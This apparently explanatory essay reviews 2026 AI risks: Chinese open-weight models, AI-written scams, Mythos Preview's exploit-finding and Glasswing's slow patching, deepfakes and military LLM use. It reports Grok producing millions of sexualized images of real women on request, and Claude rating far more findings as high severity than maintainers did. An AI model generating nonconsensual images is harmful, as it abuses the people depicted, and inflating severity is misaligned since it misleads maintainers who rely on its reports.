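The best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. Yusuf Mahmood testified to Congress in April that the usual estimate of China's lag was about seven months.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published the report that Bot Mutiny summarizes. They argue that nobody can rely on a six-month lead any longer in areas such as cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a five-month lag, so the change is smaller than the chairmen imply, but it is worrying because anyone can download Z.ai's model.

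American companies have been slower to release open models. The top American model in the committees' latest ranking came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Nvidia's Nemotron models had 30.7 million downloads by March 2026, about a thirtieth of Qwen's total. Beam, from the startup Reflection AI, is a more recent American attempt to compete.

### American companies and the House report

The committees examined three American companies in detail. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot, a fact that became public only after an outside developer noticed it. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, defining significant use as spending at least $5,000 on running them.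 Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no accusation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years. Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, an American open-weight program, and a standard way for companies to disclose which models their products contain.

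The comparison works better for hidden dependence than for the difficulty of removal. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model might take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also doesn't need any connection to its developer. The disclosure standard looks like the most useful of these proposals, since Cursor's users could not have weighed the risks of a model they didn't know they were using.

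### Beijing's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

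The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is consistent with that. But even simplified licensing would give the government a way to delay or stop a future release. American companies that depend on Chinese models would keep the versions they have already downloaded, but might not get the next ones.

### Has the strategy made money?

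Giving models away has brought in some revenue, but the specialist companies have lost far more than they earned. Osaji (2026) notes in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that downloadable models are harder to charge for because they need no connection to the provider. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Moonshot did better from Cursor. Moonshot said Cursor's use of its model was part of a commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

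Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish their accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai earned about 190 million yuan ($27 million) in the first half of 2025 and lost about 2.4 billion yuan. Around 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' computers, and releasing free models can advertise this service. MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from consumer apps, and lost $512 million, though much of the loss was an accounting charge. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees found that leading developers were still making heavy losses in late 2026 and were supported by state funds and subsidized computing.

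Alibaba is in a stronger position because it sells cloud computing, so it can profit when someone runs a free Qwen model on its servers. It has also kept some of its most capable models closed. Other companies are starting to charge too, with new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes businesses moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3 came out. Because those customers came for the low price, many could switch again if it rose.

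## How has AI changed scams and hacking?

Rhiannon Williams's entry on supercharged scams covers both fraudsters, who persuade people to hand over money or passwords, and hackers, who exploit mistakes in software. AI has made fraud cheaper to run, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more money victims have lost as a result. AI's effect on hacking is easier to see. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of newly recorded software flaws was already twice the 2025 total, largely because AI had become so good at finding them.

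### What AI changes for fraudsters

Clumsy, misspelled emails used to be a warning sign of a scam, but LLMs write fluently in dozens of languages. According to CybersecAsia, gangs in Asian scam compounds use free AI tools to write to victims in their native languages. An LLM can also tailor a message to someone's job or interests and keep up many conversations at once. Other software can copy a voice from a short recording.

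The biggest change may be the lower cost of writing personalized messages. In a hypothetical scam, one message in 1,000 brings in $500, so the average message earns 50 cents. The scam loses money if a worker paid $6 an hour spends 10 minutes on each message, because each one then costs $1. If software writes them for 2 cents each, the scam makes 48 cents per message, and people with much less to steal become worth targeting.

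Impersonation by video is older than deepfakes. In 2020 a Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli and an accomplice of a fraud in which a man in a silicone mask posed as France's defense minister on video calls. The gang asked wealthy people to help pay secret ransoms and took about €55 million. In a similar fraud in early 2024, criminals used deepfakes instead of a mask and imitated several people in one video meeting. An employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent them about $25 million after meeting deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

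### Do AI-written messages work?

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email security company Barracuda, examined nearly 500,000 malicious emails and concluded that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam. For targeted attacks, such as a fake request from the boss for an urgent payment, the figure was at least 14%, up from 7.6% a year earlier. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes but were no more urgent in tone, which suggests that criminals were mostly using AI to improve the wording of familiar scams. The study covered messages that Barracuda had detected, so we can't infer much from it about those that got through.

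Controlled experiments better show whether people fall for such messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a test on 101 people. AI researched and wrote personalized emails by itself, and 54% of the people who received them clicked the link. Emails by human experts also got 54%, and ordinary spam got 12%. When a person corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%, but each group had only about 25 people, so the difference of two percentage points amounts to less than one person.

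A larger trial, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), sent emails to about 9,000 university employees that appeared to come from inside the organization. The LLM's messages worked as well as those written by professional communicators, and sometimes better. The models tested are now old, and current ones probably write more persuasively. But even AI that only matches an expert is useful to a fraudster, because it costs a tiny fraction as much. Neither experiment measured how many people would have lost money.

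### How much have victims lost because of AI?

Reported fraud losses in the United States more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $12.5 billion, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates organized crime. AI doesn't explain the whole increase. The Federal Trade Commission's totals were $5.8 billion in 2021, $8.8 billion in 2022, $10 billion in 2023 and $12.5 billion in 2024. About 45% of the increase came by the end of 2022, before criminals could have made much use of ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November that year. Losses also grew fastest in 2022, by 52%, compared with 14% in 2023 and 25% in 2024.

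AI may still have had an effect, because losses might otherwise have leveled off. But there were other changes too, such as the growth of cryptocurrency and of scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Many of the people who send the scam messages are victims themselves. The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark’s GDP* describes a UN report from February 2026 on torture and other abuse in the compounds, which held people from at least 66 countries who had answered fake job ads.

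Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, told CybersecAsia that AI makes scam centers far more efficient and easier to scale. A case that OpenAI made public supports this. In *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to create fake lovers, investment experts and police officers, and images of forged passports and legal notices. Still, C4ADS lists Google Translate and DeepL alongside ChatGPT among the compounds' tools, and the two translation tools were available years earlier.

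Interpol found that AI contributed to 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, where losses had risen from $192 million to $484 million since 2024, according to OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026). Interpol says its report draws on a survey of 36 member countries. Police often can't tell whether AI wrote a message, and a criminal who only corrects an email with a chatbot could count the same as one who clones a voice. The 55% is therefore the share of incidents in which AI played some part, so it doesn't mean that AI caused 55% of the losses.

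### Mythos and Project Glasswing

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to break into a computer or crash it. An **exploit** is a working way to use the flaw, and a **patch** is the developer's fix. On 7 April 2026, two weeks before the magazine published its list, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

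*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The search that produced it and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this, and the ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning.

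Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their own products first. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Another 150 organizations joined in June, The Next Web reported.

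Outside tests supported much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research organization, calls Mythos a major advance in developing exploits. Both may be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills.

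The second skill matters even after a developer has released a patch, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Mythos could turn newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits within hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anyone slow to install updates is therefore in more danger than before.

### Were all the flaws patched?

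On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws Mythos found had not been patched. Williams wrongly writes that they all had been. The error may come from Anthropic's main announcement, where "they have all now been patched" refers only to three example discoveries.

The statement was still wrong in November. Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The table gives the totals from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November.

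| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A separate public ledger tracks individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed there, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the other figure, 629, is higher partly because it includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic. The higher figure is probably more accurate, but it is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

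Progress has been slow on either count. Anthropic's own count of patched flaws was 421 in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). That count rose by 208 over the next eight weeks, or about 26 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent them no more.

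Some of those reports will never need a patch. The firms' 94% confirmation rate applies only to the findings they reviewed, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, often because the maintainers had asked for every finding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Claude also seems to overstate severity. Garrity found that it rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

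KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's criticism also leaves out most of Glasswing's benefits, because the ledger doesn't cover flaws that partners find and fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Companies with paid security staff can evidently keep up much better than volunteers can.

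Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, compared with the usual 90 days in the industry. A shorter deadline gives criminals less time to find the same flaw before a fix exists. But it will be hard on maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

### What 100,000 vulnerabilities mean

Publicly reported software flaws usually receive a number in a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A second count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

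Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's models and researchers account for only 442 CVEs, or about 0.5%. Part of the growth also comes from more organizations being able to issue CVE numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, and VulnCheck says this share has stayed steady. A steady share of a much larger total still means more flaws under attack:

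- 2025: 1.4% of 48,150 ≈ 670
- 2026, to mid-November: 1.4% of 100,000 = 1,400, or more than four a day

These figures are approximate, and they conflict with Garrity's statement in August on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing from year to year. Timing may explain the difference. Garrity was discussing the first half of 2026, and Zero Day Clock had recorded only 57,883 new CVEs after eight months, so roughly 40,000 of the 100,000 came in the following ten weeks or so. Zero Day Clock also warns against dividing exploited flaws by new ones, largely because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which has raised the count of new flaws but not the count of exploited ones.

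*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) puts the exploited share of flaws discovered by AI at only about 1% in July. Most flaws are of little use to criminals, who need only a few reliable ways into widely used software. But the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), so a company that installs updates once a month will often be too late. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to set priorities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact, which makes more sense than working through 100,000 flaws in order of severity score.

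### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government before the public. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

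Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in December. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to the Financial Times.

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means recovering two prime numbers from their product. Factoring 15 into 3 × 5 is easy, but RSA-2048 uses a product of about 617 digits, and the older RSA-1024 uses one of about 309. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA-1024 within weeks.

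A weakness in an encryption algorithm can be worse than an ordinary software flaw, because it affects every program that uses the algorithm, and replacing the algorithm across the internet can take years. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. Most outsiders can't judge the December findings until the companies publish more, but the British confirmation and the companies' change of schedule are good reasons to take the findings seriously.

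AI has also greatly weakened some people's old suspicion that the National Security Agency chose the unexplained "seed" numbers behind widely used US elliptic-curve cryptography standards to create a secret backdoor. In October an unreleased Claude model worked out that the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator.

### Is AI also the best defense?

Williams hopes that AI will be the best defense against AI-assisted crime. Carlini and colleagues expect it to be, at least in the long run, but accept that attackers could have the advantage first. They compare LLMs to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers became a standard tool for developers, though people once worried that they would mainly help attackers.

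Much of the evidence on defense comes from Microsoft, which sells security software and so benefits from impressive figures. The company says it stopped about $4 billion in attempted fraud in the year to April 2025, but nobody knows how many of those attempts would have succeeded or how many an older filter would have caught. Its count of patches is easier to check because it publishes them, though the count doesn't measure whether customers are safer. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and it credits LLMs for the volume, according to Krebs on Security.

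Counting blocked messages understates how hard it is to defend against fraud. If a filter stops 99% of a million fraudulent emails, 10,000 get through. If AI lets criminals send ten times as many, the filter has to stop 99.9% to keep the number at 10,000. AI companies can help by closing criminals' accounts, as OpenAI did with the Cambodian network, but they can't do this when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Some of the best defenses don't depend on AI. For example, a relative who gets a call from a cloned voice can expose the scam by hanging up and calling back on a known number.

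In software, Glasswing's partners had only about a five-month head start before Z.ai's downloadable model reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview at building attacks. AI is likely to help defenders most with new programs, because developers can fix flaws before release without needing millions of customers to install a patch. Older software will remain harder to protect, especially if volunteers maintain it or its owners rarely update it.

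## What harm do deepfakes do, and what limits it?

Eileen Guo's entry on weaponized deepfakes mainly covers sexual images of women and political deception. The editors kept it separate from scams because these deepfakes target a person or the public rather than money. Guo doubts that technical safeguards, more careful users or new laws will solve the problem. The evidence of sexual abuse is overwhelming, while political deepfakes seem to have changed fewer minds than many people feared. Guo is right that users can't protect themselves just by looking closely, but safeguards have worked better than the entry suggests, at least where a company controls the tool and wants them to work.

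### How people make them

Older deepfakes put one person's face on another's body in an existing video. Newer ones often come from an image generator, which makes pictures from typed descriptions. A description isn't enough to reproduce a particular classmate's face, so people train the generator further on photographs of her. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the generator's tables of parameters, LoRA uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are much smaller tables. For a W with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, B might be 3,000 by 16 and A 16 by 3,000. Training then adjusts 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

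*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making a model to depict a particular person can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The researchers found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on the website Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Some of the models depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Civitai bans sexual images of real people, but many of the models had tags or descriptions that pointed to that use.

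By 2026 even the training was often unnecessary, because some chatbots could alter a single photograph on request.

### The 98% and 99% figures

The best-known statistics on sexual deepfakes are that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99% of the people in the pornographic ones are women. Euronews (2023) reported that both figures come from a 2023 study by a website that sells advice on identity fraud. The study covered 95,820 videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites.

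FactCheckNI explains that the analysts searched deepfake forums, deepfake websites and popular pornography sites. A search like that will find mostly pornography and would miss a faked speech shared on WhatsApp. The study also left out still images and audio. The 98% is therefore a poor estimate for deepfakes in general. This problem affects the 99% less because that figure covers only the pornographic videos, and a 2019 study found that women were the targets in every pornographic deepfake video it analyzed.

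Nobody knows how many deepfakes exist. Fortune (2025) cites a security company's estimate that about 500,000 were online in 2023 and 8 million in 2025. The 2023 estimate is five times the other study's count for that year. The company puts annual growth near 900%, but a 16-fold increase over two years is a fourfold increase each year, or 300%.

### Counting the Grok images

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, and users began replying to other people's photographs, asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

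Three groups estimated how many were sexual:

- Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995, or 65%. Applied to a total of 4.6 million, that makes 3 million.
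- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, used 20,000 images from the week ending 1 January. About 53% showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The 81% in Guo's entry is Bouchaud's, and it applies only to the images of people in minimal attire. Multiplying it by the share of images that show people in minimal attire gives 43% of all images, close to the New York Times figure. The CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children. The CCDH also counted revealing clothing as sexual and did not assess whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Three million is therefore not a count of nonconsensual nudes, though women's public pleas for their pictures to be deleted show that many of the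 images were abusive.

The CCDH extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children from the 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen it.

Women were the main targets in every count, but their share depends on what the researchers measured. The table's data on Civitai requests, most of which were not openly sexual, comes from *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). The data on abusive requests to Grok comes from CIR's *Grok’d*.

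| What the researchers counted | Share targeting women |
|---|---|
| Pornographic deepfake videos, 2023 | 99% |
| Downloadable deepfake models, sample of 2,000 | 96% |
| Paid requests for deepfakes on Civitai | 90% |
| Grok images of people in minimal attire | 81% |
| Abusive requests to Grok, sample of 1,625 | 72% |

Most victims are not famous. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. On the forum 4chan, people asking for sexual deepfakes often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

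### Political deepfakes

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, but no one has shown that the recording decided the result. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The US telecommunications regulator fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

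Governments make deepfakes too. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organization. The Treasury said the organization had worked with Russian military intelligence, used AI to produce disinformation and manipulated a video about a vice-presidential candidate. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a protester arrested in Minnesota, that had been altered to make her appear to be sobbing, though she looked calm in the original. A White House spokesman responded to criticism by saying "the memes will continue".

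Experiments suggest that deepfakes can mislead people, but about as much as fake audio or text can. Barari, Lucas and Munger showed more than 5,000 Americans an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Nearly half believed the video, and about as many believed the other versions. Knowing that a video is fake doesn't fully cancel its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime, and many relied on the confession when judging guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake.

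### Is the damage to trust permanent?

At the launch, the editors said many experts think the effect of deepfakes on society could be permanent. The worry is that people will stop believing true material, and some evidence supports this. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Only about one in six were deceived, but many others were left unsure, and those people trusted news on social media less. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real political videos without making them better at spotting fake ones.

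Politicians can exploit such doubts by calling a true report fake, which researchers call the **liar's dividend**. In experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that calling a scandal fake won back some support when it was reported in text, but not when there was video. They ran the experiments before convincing fake video became cheap to make, so video may offer less protection now.

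None of this shows permanent damage. The experiments measured reactions within minutes, and long-term surveys can't isolate the effect of deepfakes. Gallup found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed.

### Refusals, watermarks and provenance

The simplest safeguard is **refusal**. Software checks the request, the finished picture or both, and blocks anything forbidden. After X restricted Grok's public account in January, the share of its images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's own app and website could still make far more explicit pictures. This supports Firth's claim to TechTarget that guardrails are fairly easy to add and that political will is lacking. The claim is less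 true of open-weight image generators, because their users can remove the filter.

A **watermark** is a signal hidden in a picture. In a simple version, the generator adds 1 to the brightness of some pixels and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a secret random pattern. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the change is invisible. To check a picture, software subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies each result by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and averages them. A marked picture scores about 1 and an unmarked one about 0. With a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50, chance moves the score by only about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05, so the two are easy to tell apart. Cropping or resizing can misalign the pattern, though commercial watermarks are built to survive some editing. A picture without a watermark may still be AI-generated, since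 many generators don't add one.

**Provenance records** work like a signed label. A camera or program computes a short code from the file's contents, then uses a secret key to sign both the code and a note of how the file was made. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file has changed. Screenshots don't carry the original file's record, and websites often remove the record from files. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labeled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin.

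Both methods are better for verifying material from honest sources than for exposing abuse. They also do little for a woman whose classmates know a nude picture of her is fake and share it anyway.

### Detectors and human judgment

A **detector** is a model trained on real and fake examples to estimate whether a new file is fake. How far anyone can trust its answer depends on how common fakes are. Suppose it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images, and 1% of images are fake. Out of 10,000 images:

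- 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are real, and it flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. If half the images were fake, 95% of the flags would be correct. Detectors are therefore more useful for examining a suspicious video than for scanning a whole social network. For 90% of flags to be correct when 1% of images are fake, this detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

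Real detectors also become less accurate as generators change. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online, and the detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets.

People do no better at spotting deepfakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an experiment in which about 22% of people picked out the deepfake among five videos, even after a warning, where guessing would give 20%. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, writes that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate". It is more useful to check who posted a video and whether reliable outlets confirm it, though few people spend that much time on a post.

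### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image and its copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule and takes complaints online.

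*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported in September that James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the law, got 15 years in prison. The case also involved real images and threats of violence against many victims. Publishing a deepfake of an adult carries at most two years under the act, so other crimes must account for much of the sentence.

The law targets publishing, so it is poorly suited to acting against the tools that make deepfakes. When the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" services, it complained that they gave victims no way to request removal.

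Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other websites after the House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such videos, closed a week later. For each site they estimated what would have happened otherwise:

Ŷₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + …

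Each Y is the number of posts that week in a deepfake-free section of the same site. The researchers chose the weights w, which add up to 1, so that the weighted average matched the deepfake section's activity before the vote. Afterward, the deepfake section of one site had 737 more posts a week than the estimate, and 4chan's request board had 3,294 more. On another site, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose, but those tagged "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly.

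Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved elsewhere. That is plausible, but on the first site the rise began before the vote. Image generators were also improving quickly that spring, which would have increased AI posts even without a new law, and comparing them with posts in ordinary pornography sections can't correct for that. The data end in September 2025, eight months before the removal rule took effect, so they can't show whether the rule works.

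### France and the European Union

French prosecutors were already investigating X when they widened the case to include sexual deepfakes made with Grok, and they are treating the company as a possible accomplice. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a voluntary interview on 20 April, the day before the magazine published its list. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political.

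Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A grace period for older generators ended the same day, so they must now mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can read.

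The ban fits the problem better than a removal rule because it applies before an image exists. But it covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, so it may not apply to many of the bikini pictures that made up so much of the Grok total. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. These could settle which images the ban covers.

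The AI Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law mostly covers cases like making a deepfake of a classmate on a home computer. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such images a crime if it is likely to cause serious harm.

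## How do armed forces use generative AI to make decisions?

According to the magazine's entry on the new war room, older military algorithms did routine work such as sorting drone footage, while generative AI, mostly LLMs, now advises commanders. This is accurate for the United States, whose forces use generative AI to summarize intelligence, rank targets and propose plans. There is much less public evidence that the advice is good, or that people check it properly when they have little time.

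### From spotting objects to giving advice

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. (Google worked on it at first but let its contract lapse after employees protested.) The original software was an image detector, a neural network that learns from pictures in which people have labeled the objects. It draws a box around each object in a new picture and gives a probability for each object type on a fixed list, such as 0.8 for "truck" and 0.1 for "bus".

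An LLM isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so an analyst can ask it to summarize 200 intelligence reports, rank 30 possible targets or draft a plan of attack. Its mistakes are also harder to find. An analyst can check a box around a truck by looking at the picture, but to check a summary of 200 reports, they have to read the reports.

Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir that combines image recognition with many other tools, reportedly including Anthropic's Claude. A simplified example shows how one piece of information might pass through such a system:

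1. A drone films a truck next to a building. The image detector marks it as a possible missile launcher, with a probability of 0.7.
2. The software puts the sighting on a shared map, alongside radar signals and intercepted messages from the same place.
3. An analyst looks up the building in an intelligence database and checks a list of places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals.
4. An LLM summarizes the reports on the site and ranks it against other possible targets.
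5. The software proposes a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack.
6. A commander, often with a military lawyer's advice, approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven built a shared picture and proposed attacks during the 2026 war.

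The database is a weak point. If it lists a school as a barracks, an LLM that relies on it will repeat the error in a fluent summary, and the commander will see a well-organized case for attacking what is actually a school.

### Trials and everyday use

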